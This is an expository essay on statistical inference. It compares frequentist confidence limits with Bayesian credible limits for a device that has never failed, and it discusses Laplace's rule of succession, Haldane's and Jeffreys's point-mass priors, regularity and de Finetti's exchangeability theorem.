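For the frequentist answer, she looks for the value of *p* at which a clean run of 100 would have a probability of only 5%. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* gives this calculation for patients and side effects. The probability of a clean run is (1 − *p*)^100, so

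(1 − *p*)^100 = 0.05, and *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/100) = 0.0295.

The 95% upper limit is therefore 2.95%. A shortcut called the rule of three divides 3 by the number of trials, which here gives 3%. It works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and the logarithm of 1 − *p* is close to −*p* when *p* is small, so the equation becomes approximately −100*p* = −3.

Drug companies use the rule of three for side effects that did not appear in their trials. If none of 3,000 patients had a stroke, for example, the rule gives an upper limit of 1 in 1,000 for the risk. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, nobody knows where the rule came from, but it was first discussed in the medical literature in 1975.

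A run of trials without a failure can support the claim that the chance of failure is below some small value, but it does not show that the chance is zero. A device with a 0.5% chance of failing on each trial gets through 100 trials without a failure about 61% of the time. *Practical Boundary Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential Binary Models* (2026) calculates that it would get through 1,000 trials about 0.7% of the time. If an engineer approves a device as having a chance of failure below 1% only after 299 trials in a row without a failure, she will wrongly approve at most 5% of the devices whose chance is 1% or more.

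For the Bayesian answer, Ana needs a prior. Suppose she spreads her credence evenly over all values of *p* from 0 to 1. *Probability and Measurement Uncertainty in Physics* shows that after *n* clean trials, her credence that *p* is below some value *u* should be 1 − (1 − *u*)^(*n*+1). Setting this to 0.95 with *n* = 100 gives

*u* = 1 − 0.05^(1/101) = 0.0292.

Ana should be 95% confident that the chance is below 2.92%. The three methods give similar answers except when there are few trials:

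| Clean trials | Exact 95% confidence limit | Rule of three | 95% credible limit, uniform prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 30% | 23.8% |
| 100 | 2.95% | 3% | 2.92% |
| 1,000 | 0.299% | 0.3% | 0.299% |

### Why the numbers agree and the meanings do not

The two formulas differ only in that the confidence limit uses *n* and the credible limit uses *n* + 1. The uniform prior in effect adds one clean trial, so the confidence limit after 100 clean trials equals the credible limit after 99. *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2013) finds a similar relationship for any number of failures and describes the exact confidence interval as essentially the uniform-prior interval with the prior information removed.

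Physicists who count rare events find the same agreement. *Practical Statistics for Particle Physics* (2019) tentatively calls it a coincidence and points out that it does not extend to lower limits. For Ana's device, the exact 95% lower limit after a clean run is zero, because a device that can't fail would certainly have a clean run. With the uniform prior, she should be 95% confident that the chance of failure is above 0.05%. She has no evidence that the device can fail at all, so that confidence comes from her prior, which gave very little credence to chances below 0.05%.

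The confidence limit of 2.95% means that if the chance were any higher, a clean run would happen less than 5% of the time. The credible limit of 2.92% instead describes how confident Ana should be about this device, so it depends on her prior. If she spread her credence evenly over the orders of magnitude from one in a million to 1, her 95% credible limit would be about 0.6%, while the confidence limit would stay at 2.95%. Neither prior gives any weight to a chance of exactly zero, and giving it some would change the credible limit again.

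The confidence limit can depend on facts that make no difference to a Bayesian. Suppose a particle detector registers two false events per run on average, and in one run it registers nothing. A physicist wants an upper limit on the average number of real events per run. The simplest 95% confidence limit is 3 − 2 = 1, because an average of more than 3 events in total would make an empty run less than 5% probable. If the detector averaged four false events per run, the same calculation would give −1, which is impossible.

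When a detector registers no events in a run, the 95% credible limit with a uniform prior is 3, regardless of how many false events the detector usually registers. *Interval estimation in the presence of nuisance parameters* explains that a Bayesian who sees an empty run knows it contained no false events, so how many there might have been no longer matters.

### A device from a known factory

Even a frequentist will sometimes use a probability distribution over chances. Suppose a factory makes two kinds of device that look the same. The good ones, 1% of the output, have a 0.001 chance of failing on each trial, and the other 99% have a 0.05 chance. Ana picks a device at random.

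Before she picks, she has a 1% physical chance of getting a good device. Afterwards, as with the lamp machine once the technician had wired it, the device's chance of failing is fixed, and the 1% is only her credence that the device is good.

Ana then runs 100 trials and sees no failures. Imagine 100,000 people doing the same:

| Kind of device | Number picked | Probability of a clean run | Clean runs |
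|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 1,000 | 90.5% | 905 |
| Bad | 99,000 | 0.59% | 586 |

Of the 1,491 devices with clean runs, 905 (about 61%) are good, so Ana should be 61% confident that hers is good. Neyman's theory permits this use of Bayes' theorem because the share of good devices is a physical fact about the factory. A frequentist would report the 61% as the share of good devices among those with clean runs, and a Bayesian would add that it should also be Ana's degree of confidence about her own device.

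Ana's 95% confidence interval runs from 0 to 2.95%, so it contains the device's chance only if the device is good. Among people who see a clean run, the interval contains the device's chance 61% of the time. The procedure still meets its 95% level, because its intervals contain the chance for about 96% of all the devices people pick, but its errors are concentrated among the devices that did unusually well.

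A Bayesian who used the uniform prior would be 95% confident that the chance was below 2.92%, but would also be right only 61% of the time. The uniform prior may be reasonable for someone who knows nothing about the factory, but anyone who knows the mix should base the prior on it.

Neyman thought such cases were rare, because most unknown quantities don't come from a random draw, and when they do, we usually don't know the proportions. In 1977 he described a clinic that measures the blood sugar of thousands of patients. Their true levels form a real distribution, which could serve as a prior for the next patient, but the clinic has only imperfect measurements. The statistician Herbert Robbins developed a method known as empirical Bayes, which uses data from earlier cases to improve the estimate for a new one, and Neyman called the idea brilliant.

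### Where the prior comes from

Without a factory record, Ana has to get her prior from somewhere else. Frequentists' main objection to Bayesian methods is that they require such a prior. The geneticist and statistician R. A. Fisher (1922) compared the paradox at the heart of "inverse probability", an old name for reasoning from data back to their causes, to "an impenetrable jungle" that held up progress in statistics. Neyman objected more specifically that if a statistician chooses a prior by intuition, nothing guarantees that her 95% intervals will contain the true value 95% of the time.

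One response is to give equal credence to possibilities when the evidence favours none of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this threatens to be circular, because the obvious way to define evidence that favours none of the possibilities is as evidence that makes them equally probable. As with the origin of life, the answer may also depend on what Ana spreads her credence evenly over.

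Baez accepts that the choice of prior is subjective, although evidence such as the symmetry of a coin can guide it. Youssef adds that a bad prior will eventually lead to bad predictions, and that science progresses by finding this out.

This reply is good when there are plenty of data, but weaker when nobody has seen the event happen. If a device fails 30 times in 1,000 trials, Ana's expected chance of failure is 3.1% with the uniform prior and 3.0% with the prior spread over orders of magnitude. After 100 trials without a failure, the two priors give credible limits of 2.9% and 0.6%, and it could take many more trials to show which prior was better.

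Bayesians can also point out that frequentists rely on judgement, and Neyman agreed. When a laboratory tests whether a food additive causes cancer, the manufacturer may most want to avoid condemning a harmless product, while consumers most want to avoid approving a dangerous one. Neyman held that the choice of which mistake to guard against more strictly is subjective. But a frequentist can consistently accept this judgement about how bad each mistake would be and still object to a prior, which is a judgement about what is true.

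### Silence about the single case

Bayesians complain that frequentists don't answer the question people usually ask. Suppose Ana has to decide whether to install her device in an aircraft, and wants to know how probable it is that this device's chance of failing is below 3%. Neyman considered whether a particular interval has a 95% probability of containing the true value, and wrote that the answer was "obviously in the negative". *Semantic and cognitive tools to aid statistical science* recounts that when he presented confidence intervals to the Royal Statistical Society in 1934, the statistician Arthur Bowley asked whether the confidence was "a confidence trick". The paper recommends the term "compatibility" instead of "confidence", to discourage people from reading the intervals as probabilities.

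Morey and colleagues give the example of Florida, which may not execute a person with an intellectual disability and used a true IQ below 70 as its criterion. IQ tests are imprecise, so a court might ask how confident it should be that a prisoner's true IQ is below 70. A confidence procedure calculates its limits from the data and can't give a probability for a range that the law has fixed in advance. A Bayesian can give one for any range, given a prior. She can also use Laplace's rule to give a credence that Ana's device will fail on its next trial.

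Neyman replied that statistics should guide behaviour. A person who follows a confidence procedure acts as if the true value were in the interval, without having to believe it is. Over a lifetime of different problems, she will rarely be wrong, and she never needs a prior. This appeals to a regulator who approves hundreds of drugs and has to justify the rules to companies and patients who would choose different priors. It is less helpful to Ana, who has one device. If she knows that it came from a factory where 99% of the output is bad, she would be foolish to ignore that just because her procedure works well on average.

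The two schools are partly talking about different quantities, physical chance and credence. Neyman was right that the physical chance of the device's *p* lying between 0 and 2.95% is now 0 or 1, but Ana can still have a credence about whether it does, as she could about a coin that has landed out of her sight.

### Calibration

Both schools can agree that being wrong more often than one expects is bad. A person is calibrated if the things she is 70% confident of are true about 70% of the time. In the factory example, a credence of 61% after a clean run is calibrated, while 95% is overconfident. Anyone can check this by opening the devices, whatever their view of probability.

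Confidence and credible intervals are calibrated in different senses. A 95% confidence procedure gives intervals that contain the true chance at least 95% of the time, whatever that chance is, but it may do much worse for particular data, as it did for the clean runs. A 95% credible interval contains the true chance 95% of the time for any data, provided that chances occur in the proportions given by the prior. That rate is an average over the prior, and it may be much lower for a particular value of the chance.

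For example, suppose a device's chance of failing is one in 10,000, and Ben uses a uniform prior. After each set of 100 trials, he states a value that he is 95% confident the chance exceeds. The lowest value he can state is 0.05%, when the device never fails, and this is five times the true chance, so he will be wrong every time. If he were picking devices whose chances were spread evenly between 0 and 1, he would be right 95% of the time, because very few of them would have a chance this small.

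## Giving weight to a chance of exactly zero or one

A uniform prior gives very little credence to tiny chances, and none to a chance of exactly 0 or 1. That is a strange starting point for some questions. A chemist may well suspect that an unknown powder always dissolves in water, but if she starts with a uniform prior, no amount of testing could convince her that it does.

### Laplace's rule of succession

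Suppose Ana has a new lamp machine and knows nothing about its wiring, so she spreads her credence evenly over every possible chance, from 0 to 1, that the lamp lights when she presses the button. The lamp lights on each of the first *n* presses. How confident should she be that it will light on the next one?

If the chance of light is *p*, the chance of *n* lights in a row is *p*^*n*. Ana's initial credence in such a run is the average of *p*^*n* over all values of *p*, which is the integral of *p*^*n* from 0 to 1, or 1/(*n* + 1). Her initial credence in a run of *n* + 1 lights is likewise 1/(*n* + 2). To get her credence in one more light, given the first *n*, she divides the second number by the first:

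(1/(*n* + 2)) / (1/(*n* + 1)) = (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2).

This is the rule of succession of the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, who used the uniform prior in 1774. If the lamp has lit on every press so far, the probability that it lights on the next is 2/3 after one press and 11/12 after ten. If it has lit on only *r* of *n* presses, the probability is (*r* + 1)/(*n* + 2).

Those numbers look sensible enough for a single press, but not for a longer run of future presses. Ana's credence that the next *m* presses will all produce light is, by the same division, (*n* + 1)/(*n* + *m* + 1). After ten lights, her credence that the next 11 presses will all succeed is only 11/22, or 1/2. The fraction shrinks towards zero as *m* grows, so her credence that the lamp will light on every press forever is zero, even after ten billion lights.

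A uniform prior gives each range of chances a credence equal to its width, so the single value 1, which has no width, gets a credence of zero. Bayes' theorem multiplies the prior credence by a factor that depends on the evidence, so a credence of zero stays at zero.

Augustus De Morgan, who promoted Laplace's work in England, had noticed this by 1847, when he calculated that after 100 agreeing cases the odds are 1,000 to 101 against the next 1,000 all agreeing. Wagenmakers, Zabell and Gronau (2023), in *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession*, quote his defence of the rule, which is that a bare count of cases gives only a minimum probability, and people also bring to it a strong belief that nature follows uniform laws. This diagnosis seems right, but it leaves open how to include that belief in the calculation.

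The philosopher C. D. Broad pointed out the same problem in finite populations in 1918. Suppose there are a million apple trees, and every number of apple-bearing trees from none to a million is initially equally probable. After finding that all of the first 1,000 trees checked bear apples, one should be about 0.1% confident that the whole million do. The geophysicist Harold Jeffreys called this kind of result "preposterous". According to *J. B. S. Haldane's Contribution to the Bayes Factor Hypothesis Test* (Etz and Wagenmakers, 2015), it prompted Jeffreys and the mathematician Dorothy Wrinch to argue, in papers from 1919 to 1923, that a general law must start with a positive probability that does not depend on how many cases it covers.

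### Haldane's remedy

The biologist Haldane turned this idea into a formula in 1932. In its simplest version, Ana puts half of her credence on the hypothesis that the chance of light is exactly 1 and spreads the other half evenly over all chances from 0 to 1. A positive amount of credence on one exact value is called a point mass. The claim that every case will agree is called a universal generalisation, or "the law" here.

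If the law is true, *n* lights in a row were certain. If it is false, every number of lights from 0 to *n* was equally probable, so a full run had probability 1/(*n* + 1). Ana's credence in the law after *n* lights should therefore be

(1/2) / (1/2 + 1/2 × 1/(*n* + 1)) = (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2).

Haldane's fraction is the same as Laplace's, but it is a credence about all the presses rather than just one more.

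To predict the next press, Ana averages over the two hypotheses. The law makes light certain, and if it is false she falls back on Laplace's rule:

(*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2) × 1 + 1/(*n* + 2) × (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2) = (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2) × (*n* + 3)/(*n* + 2).

Her credence in an exception on the next press is then 1/(*n* + 2)², compared with 1/(*n* + 2) under Laplace's rule. After ten lights, her credence is 1 in 144 instead of 1 in 12.

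The two rules differ most for long runs. Ana's credence that the next 11 presses all succeed is now 11/12 + 1/12 × 1/2, or 23/24.

| Prediction after ten lights | Laplace | Haldane |
|---|---|---|
| The next press lights | 91.7% | 99.3% |
| The next 11 all light | 50% | 95.8% |
| The next 100 all light | 9.9% | 92.5% |
| The next 1,000 all light | 1.1% | 91.8% |
| Every future press lights | 0% | 91.7% |

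Haldane's own formulas allow any starting credence *k* in the law, and one of them contains a mistake. The credence that the next case is an exception should be (1 − *k*)/((*n* + 2)(*nk* + 1)), but the 1932 paper has 1 in the numerator instead of 1 − *k*. The printed formula gives twice the correct value when *k* is one half, and it still gives exceptions some probability when *k* is 1, which means Ana is certain of the law from the outset. Wagenmakers and colleagues point out the mistake and presume that it was a typographical error.

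They also apply the remedy to Goldbach's conjecture, which holds that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Nobody had proved it when they wrote, but computers had checked about 2 × 10^18 cases and found no exception. The rule would multiply the odds in favour of the conjecture by that number. This is probably too large an increase, because the computers checked the smallest even numbers in order, and these are not a random sample of all even numbers.

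Haldane had a physical reason, from genetics, for putting a point mass on a chance of exactly 0.5. The plant *Primula sinensis* has 12 pairs of chromosomes of roughly equal size, so two genes picked at random lie on different chromosomes in 11 cases out of 12. If they do, the chance that an offspring shows a new combination of the two traits is exactly 0.5. If they share a chromosome, that chance may be anything from 0 to 0.5. Haldane therefore put 11/12 of the credence on exactly 0.5 and spread the rest evenly below it. Even a point mass this large can lose most of its credence. If 160 of 400 seedlings show new combinations, the credence in exactly 0.5 falls from 92% to 2.8%.

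### Jeffreys's thirds

Haldane's prior favours the lamp lighting. Before the first press, Ana would be 75% confident that it will light, because half of her credence is on a chance of 1 and the other half is spread over chances that average 1/2. A year later Jeffreys proposed a symmetrical version, with one third of the credence on 0, one third on 1, and one third on everything between. He stated it for finite populations, but it also works for chances.

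Ana's credence in light on the first press is now 1/2, although she is two-thirds confident that the chance is 0 or 1. Once the lamp lights, she can rule out a chance of 0. She gave the other two hypotheses equal credence at the start, so from here on her credences match those from Haldane's equal split between them. After a single light, she is 2/3 confident that the lamp always lights and 8/9 confident that it will light next time. If it then stays dark, she can rule out a chance of 1 too, and she returns to Laplace's rule.

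Someone could also put a credence of a quarter on a chance of 0, a quarter on a chance of 1, and spread the remaining half evenly over the chances in between. After ten presses that all produce light, their credence that the chance is 1 would be 11/13, or about 85%, and their credence that the next press will produce light would be 98.7%.

Philosophers later reached similar results in a different way. Rudolf Carnap tried to work out how strongly a given set of observations supports a prediction. In his system, a universal statement about an infinite universe gets zero support from any finite evidence, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes. In the 1960s and 1970s, Jaakko Hintikka and others found that this changes if predictions may also depend on how many kinds of thing have been observed so far. Someone who has drawn only red marbles can then have some credence that all the marbles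 are red. If she draws a blue one, she rejects that hypothesis, but she can still have some credence that every marble is red or blue.

### A device that may be unable to fail

The same arithmetic applies to the device that got through 100 trials without failing, with the point mass on a chance of failure of exactly 0. This is in fact the case that Haldane worked out. If Ana starts with credence *k* that the device cannot fail and spreads the rest evenly, her credence after *n* clean trials is

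(*n* + 1)*k* / (*nk* + 1).

If she gives a credence *k* of one half to a chance of exactly zero and spreads the rest uniformly, then after 100 trials without a failure her credence that the chance is zero is 101/102, or about 99%. Her 95% credible limit is exactly zero, compared with 2.92% under a uniform prior alone, while the confidence limit stays at 2.95%. Her credence in a failure on the next trial is 1 in 10,404 instead of 1 in 102.

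It would be a mistake to report this as "100 trials showed with 99% confidence that the device can't fail". The answer depends on how much credence Ana put on zero and also on how she spread the rest:

| Starting credence in a chance of exactly 0 | Posterior, rest spread evenly over chances | Posterior, rest spread evenly over orders of magnitude from 10^-6 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99% | 62% |
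| 10% | 92% | 15% |
| 1% | 50% | 1.6% |
| 0% | 0% | 0% |

The trials multiply the odds on "cannot fail" by 101 in the middle column and by only 1.6 in the last. Under the even spread, the alternative to "cannot fail" is a device with an average failure rate of one half, so a clean run is strong evidence against it. The spread over orders of magnitude includes many devices that hardly ever fail, and these would usually have a clean run too. If the only alternative were a chance of one in a million, 100 clean trials would raise Ana's credence in a chance of zero from 50% to 50.0025%.

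Wagenmakers and colleagues vary the spread in a similar way, by giving more weight to chances of failure near zero. If this lowers the average chance of failure from 50% to about 9%, then 100 trials without a failure multiply the odds that the chance is exactly zero by 11. A person who started out 50% confident of this ends up 92% confident.

Haldane pointed out that with enough clean trials the credence in zero approaches 1, however small *k* was. This can take a long time. With an even spread and a *k* of one in a million, Ana needs about a million clean trials to reach 50%.

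So the starting credence needs a reason. Jeffreys held that equal credences in a law and its denial were the formal way of saying that we don't know which is true. This is hard to accept as a general rule, because Ana could say the same of the hypothesis that the chance of failure is exactly 0.01, and she can't give half her credence to every such hypothesis. For a powder in water, chemistry supplies a reason to give substantial credence to chances of exactly 0 and 1. For a device with moving parts, which can wear out or arrive with a crack, there is little reason to give much credence to a chance of exactly 0, and then the 99% means little.

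### The other Haldane prior

When statisticians speak of "the Haldane prior", they usually mean the U-shaped prior that Kipping and Lewis adapted for alien civilisations. It comes from the same 1932 paper but has no point masses. The credence near each value of *p* is proportional to

1 / (*p*(1 − *p*)),

which rises without limit towards both 0 and 1. Etz and Wagenmakers note that Jeffreys had published it eight months before Haldane submitted the paper. Brewer, who objected to uniform priors for the origin of life, suggested this one, or a modified form of it, as a more realistic picture of ignorance. It is uniform over the logarithm of the odds, *p*/(1 − *p*). Odds between 1 to 1,000 and 1 to 100 get as much credence as odds between 1 to 10 and even.

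The best-known argument for giving weight to a chance of exactly zero or one comes from Jaynes (1968), in *Prior Probabilities*. A chemist finds a jar of an unlabelled compound and does not know whether it dissolves in water. One small sample dissolves, and she immediately infers that all of it will. Jaynes thought this inference was justified, though not quite a proof. Under Laplace's rule, her credence that even the next sample will dissolve is only 2/3.

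Jaynes also gave a derivation, which starts with a crowd of people who hold every sort of opinion about the chance of success because they have read conflicting newspapers. They all receive the same new piece of evidence, which by Bayes' theorem multiplies each person's odds by the same factor. Some people therefore move into any given range of opinion and others move out of it. Jaynes called the crowd completely ignorant if the number of people in every range stays the same, whatever the factor. Multiplying odds by a factor shifts their logarithms by a fixed amount, so the numbers stay the same only if the crowd is spread uniformly over the logarithm of the odds.

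With this prior, the expected chance of success is the observed frequency, *r*/*n*, once both results have occurred. If the chemist starts with this prior and sees one success and one failure, her posterior is the uniform distribution. Jaynes concluded that a uniform prior suits someone who already knows that both results are physically possible, and that the other prior suits someone who doesn't know that.

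But credences must sum to 1, and the sum under this prior is infinite, because it gives the same share to each tenfold step in the odds and the steps towards a chance of 0 or 1 never end. Statisticians call such a prior improper. The first few results often fix the problem, but not if they all agree. After any number of successes and no failures, the credence close to 1 still has an infinite sum, so the calculation gives no probabilities in the case of the chemical.

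Suppose the chemist cuts off the ends of the prior, allowing no chance within one in a million of 0 or 1. After one sample dissolves, she should be about 67% confident that the chance is above 0.99. With a cut-off of 10^-12 she should be 83% confident, and with 10^-100, 98%. So her confidence depends on a cut-off that she has no evidence for, as it did with the priors for life on a billion planets. Jaynes accepted that the uncut prior describes no realistic state of knowledge, and regarded it as a first step towards a prior that does. For the jar, Jeffreys's thirds are easier to defend, because they sum to 1 and make explicit how much credence goes to "always" and to "never".

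### Exactly zero and almost zero

A chance of exactly zero and a chance of one in a million are hard to tell apart by testing, but a single failure affects credence in them very differently. Suppose Ana is 90% confident that her device cannot fail, 9% confident that it fails once in a million trials, and 1% confident that it fails once in a hundred. If it then fails, her credence in "cannot fail" drops to zero and stays there. Her credence in "once in a million" also drops, to about 0.09%, because the failure was far more probable on the third hypothesis. But if 1,000 trials without a failure follow, it rises to about 95%.

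As one example, Haldane's 1932 paper suggested that the proportion of hydrogen atoms with an atomic weight between 1.9 and 2.1 might be exactly zero, since very large samples contained none. The Cambridge Philosophical Society heard the paper in December 1931. That same winter, the American chemist Harold Urey and colleagues announced the discovery of deuterium, a form of hydrogen with an atomic weight of about 2.01. Deuterium makes up roughly one hydrogen atom in 6,400, so the proportion is small but not zero.

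Life began on Earth, so the chance that it begins on a planet like Earth can't be exactly zero. The chance may still be very close to zero, but the difference matters if there are enough planets.

If chance is a limiting frequency, a chance of exactly 1 also doesn't guarantee that the law is true. Wagenmakers and colleagues mention a sequence with several failures among its first ten results and only successes afterwards. The frequency of success approaches 1 because the failures make up a shrinking share of the results, but the law is false. There can even be infinitely many exceptions. A lamp that stayed dark on exactly the prime-numbered presses would fail infinitely often, but the share of failures would shrink towards zero because primes become rarer among larger numbers.

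Propensities don't remove the difficulty altogether, because some possible events have a chance of zero. For example, the pointer of a fair spinner can stop at any point on a circle. The chance that it stops within a given arc is that arc's share of the circle. A single point has no length, so the chance of stopping there is zero. But the pointer has to stop somewhere, and wherever it stops, an event with a chance of zero has happened. Similarly, the chance that a fair coin lands heads on every one of infinitely many tosses is zero, even though each toss could land heads.

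This doesn't weaken the conclusion about Ana's device. Her failure refuted "chance zero" because it had a positive chance under other hypotheses. But every smooth hypothesis about the spinner gives each exact stopping point a chance of zero, so a result can't count against one of them merely because its chance was zero. In practice the problem rarely arises, because instruments report a small range rather than a point.

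### Whether every possibility should get some credence

Some philosophers and statisticians, including Jeffreys, have endorsed a rule called regularity, which says that a rational person gives zero credence only to what is impossible. The uniform prior breaks this rule because it gives zero credence to the hypothesis that the device cannot fail. Lewis thought that reasonable initial credences had to be regular, because anyone who starts with zero credence in something possible and learns by conditionalizing "would stubbornly refuse to believe some propositions no matter what the evidence".

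Regularity is a weak demand in one way. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone who is 99.9% confident that a certain sentence rules the universe satisfies regularity, but someone who gives that claim zero credence violates it.

It also demands too much, because no one can give positive credence to every possible value of the chance. At most ten rival values can each have a credence of 1/10 or more, since the total cannot exceed 1. At most 100 can each have a credence of 1/100 or more, and so on. Anyone could therefore list all the values with positive credence, though the list might never end. Georg Cantor proved in the nineteenth century that no list can contain every number between 0 and 1, so almost all exact values of the chance get zero credence whatever Ana does. Haldane's mixture gives positive credence to one exact value and Jeffreys's thirds give it to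 two, but both leave uncountably many at zero.

Lewis and the philosopher Brian Skyrms allowed credences to be infinitesimal, which means above zero but smaller than any ordinary positive number. Every point on the spinner can then have a credence above zero. The mathematician Abraham Robinson had shown in the 1960s how to extend the ordinary numbers to include infinitesimals.

*More Trouble for Regular Probabilities* argues that this gives up something important, because regular probabilities can't stay the same when we shift or rotate a set of outcomes. Suppose we mark a point on the spinner's circle, then the point one radian further round, and so on forever. No two marks coincide, because a full turn is an irrational number of radians. If we rotate the whole set by one radian, each mark moves to where the next one was, so the new set is the old one without its first point. Under regularity,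 the new set must be less probable, since it has lost a possible outcome. But the spinner is fair, so rotating a set should not change its chance.

Easwaran (2014), in *Regularity and Hyperreal Credences*, replies to Lewis that a credence of zero can still rise with new evidence. Suppose someone learns that the spinner stopped either exactly north or exactly south. She should then be 50% confident of north, although her earlier credence in north was zero. The usual definition of conditional probability can't give this result, because it would require dividing zero by zero, but other theories avoid the division by taking conditional credences as basic. A person also doesn't need the number 0 to keep track of what is possible, because she has her set of open possibilities for that. These theories have their own problems. Thong (2025), in *Not staying regular?*, proves that ordinary real-valued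 credences, even with basic conditional ones, conflict with some plausible ways of ranking the events in a lottery over all the whole numbers, given further assumptions about when one event deserves more confidence than another.

Easwaran also argues that ordinary evidence cannot raise an infinitesimal credence to an ordinary positive number, just as it cannot raise a credence of zero. Learning something can at most divide a person's credence in a hypothesis by her earlier credence in what she learned. If Ana has an infinitesimal credence that her device cannot fail, and spreads the rest evenly, her initial credence in 100 clean trials is about 1/101. A clean run therefore multiplies the infinitesimal by at most about 101, and the result is still infinitesimal, as it would be after a billion clean trials. She would satisfy regularity but never come to believe the law. Haldane's remedy therefore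 needs an ordinary positive credence, such as one half or one in a million, and regularity alone does not guarantee one.

In *A Classical Way Forward for the Regularity and Normalization Problems*, Pruss (2021) proposes keeping ordinary probabilities and choosing ones that preserve "enough" regularity for the cases that come up in science. Haldane's point masses fit that proposal well. A person can put ordinary credence on the few exact values she has some reason to take seriously, such as 0 and 1 for the powder or 0.5 for the primula, and spread the rest smoothly over the other values.

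## Whether there are physical chances to be uncertain about

Bruno de Finetti, who defined probability as a betting rate, thought there were no physical chances to be uncertain about. He wrote "PROBABILITY DOES NOT EXIST" in the preface to his 1974 textbook (quoted in Bayesian Spectacles' *Probability Does Not Exist (Part III)*). He compared belief in probability to belief in phlogiston, the cosmic ether, fairies and witches. According to Costa's *What De Finetti Really Meant When He Said “PROBABILITY DOES NOT EXIST”*, he was denying only that probability is an objective property of the world, not that people have credences.

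If physical chances do not exist, it is unclear what a statistician is doing when she tosses a coin a thousand times to estimate its chance of landing heads. De Finetti answered with a theorem he proved in the 1930s.

### Exchangeable draws

An urn holds red and blue marbles in unknown proportions. Three times, Ana draws a marble, notes its colour, puts it back and shakes the urn. If she gets one red and two blues, she has no reason to expect the red to come first rather than second or third. She therefore has equal credence in red-blue-blue, blue-red-blue and blue-blue-red, and equal credence in the three sequences with two reds.

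Ana's credences are exchangeable, which means that her credence in a sequence depends on how many reds it contains and not on their order. Both columns of credences below have this property:

| Sequence | Credence, proportions unknown | Credence, half the marbles known to be red |
|---|---|---|
| Three reds | 1/4 | 1/8 |
| Each of the three sequences with two reds | 1/12 | 1/8 |
| Each of the three sequences with one red | 1/12 | 1/8 |
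| Three blues | 1/4 | 1/8 |

In the last column the draws are independent, so two reds in a row don't change Ana's credence in a third red. In the middle column they raise it from 1/2 to 3/4, since 1/4 divided by (1/4 + 1/12) is 3/4. Exchangeable credences therefore allow a person to learn from experience.

Now suppose Ana's credences would stay exchangeable however many times she drew. De Finetti proved that her credence in any particular sequence of *n* draws with *k* reds must then equal

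∫ *p*^*k* (1 − *p*)^(*n*−*k*) dμ(*p*), taken from *p* = 0 to *p* = 1,

for exactly one distribution μ. The expression *p*^*k* (1 − *p*)^(*n*−*k*) is the probability of the sequence if the draws are independent and each has a chance *p* of giving red. The integral averages this over the possible values of *p*, using μ as the weights. The middle column comes from a uniform μ, for which the integral of *p*²(1 − *p*) is 1/12.

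Poirier (2010), in *Exchangeability, Representation Theorems, and Subjectivity*, describes such credences as mixtures of independent coin-tossing experiments. Ana has to reason as if the urn had an unknown chance of giving red and μ were her credence about that chance, even if she has never thought about chances.

Schwarz (2025) sketches a proof in *De Finetti's Gambit*. Ana's *n* draws are treated as the start of a much longer series of *N* draws, of which a share *r* are red. Under exchangeability every order is equally probable, so the first *n* results are like marbles drawn without replacement from an urn of *N* marbles, of which a share *r* are red. If *N* is huge, removing a few marbles hardly changes the proportions, so the draws are almost independent, each with chance *r* of red. Ana doesn't know *r*, so she averages over its possible values. As *N* grows without limit, the approximation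 becomes exact and her credences about *r* converge to μ.

### Two draws from a small urn

The theorem can fail for a short series. Suppose an urn holds one red and one blue marble, and Ana draws both, one after the other. She has a credence of 1/2 in red-blue and 1/2 in blue-red, so her credences are exchangeable. But no mixture of independent draws can produce them. Her credence in two reds is 0, and the average of *p*² is 0 only if *p* is certainly 0. Her credence in two blues is also 0, which would require *p* to be certainly 1.

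In any mixture, one success can never make the next less probable, so the credence in two successes is at least the square of the credence in one. For this urn, that minimum would be 1/4, but the credence in two reds is 0 because drawing the red marble makes a second red impossible.

The problem gets smaller as the possible series gets longer. With 1,000 marbles, half of them red, the credence in drawing two reds is 0.24975, compared with 0.25 for independent draws. The theorem is therefore a good approximation for coin tosses and for large numbers of planets, even though neither series is endless.

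### Reasoning as if there were a chance

Herrmann, Levinstein and Mohseni (2025), in *Chance is in the Map, not the Territory*, an essay on LessWrong, use the theorem to argue that people can do without physical chances. They follow the philosopher Brian Skyrms, who asked what role the idea of chance plays in our reasoning and whether something else could fill it. On their view, a doctor who says that a treatment has a 60% chance of success need not be describing a physical property of the treatment. Her credences about patients are exchangeable, and after many results the distribution that represents those credences has narrowed to values near 0.6. Herrmann and colleagues compare chances to latitude and longitude, which are useful on a map although there are no such lines on the ground.

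The translation also works for Ana's lamp machine. She is 50% confident that the first press will produce light, but sure that the chance of light is close to 0 or 1. A follower of de Finetti can express that certainty as credences about what the lamp will do. Ana is 99.8% confident that the second press will have the same result as the first, and 99% confident that ten presses will all have the same result. Ben is only 0.2% confident that ten tosses of his fair coin will all land the same way.

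When Ana conditionalizes on what she sees, μ also changes exactly as a credence about an unknown chance would change under Bayes' theorem. The numbers for Laplace's rule, the credible limits for a device that has never failed and Haldane's point mass are therefore the same whether or not there are physical chances. For example, a point mass on a chance of 1 corresponds to a credence that the lamp will light on every press, however long the series.

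None of this shows that there are no chances. The theorem describes the structure of a person's credences, and it applies equally to someone who believes in chances. Readers of the LessWrong essay objected that a probability in the mind can coexist with one in the world. Herrmann replied that the theorem indeed doesn't rule out chances, and shows only that standard statistical reasoning doesn't need them.

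The *p* in the theorem also need not be the chance on any single trial. Suppose the technician builds a new machine for every press and wires each one according to its own fair coin toss. Ana's credences about the series are then the same as Ben's about his coin, so μ puts all its weight on *p* = 0.5. But each machine's chance of producing light is either 0.001 or 0.999. The 0.5 is the share of presses that Ana expects to produce light in the long run.

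### Why treat the trials as exchangeable?

A believer in chances can ask why Ana should ignore the order of the results unless she already thinks the setup has a stable chance. Suppose a coin lands heads, tails, heads, tails and so on for 20 tosses. Most people would now expect heads, and Schwarz's *De Finetti's theorem without symmetries?* uses this example to support the claim that rational credences are not exchangeable. If they were, any sequence of ten heads and ten tails would support the same prediction.

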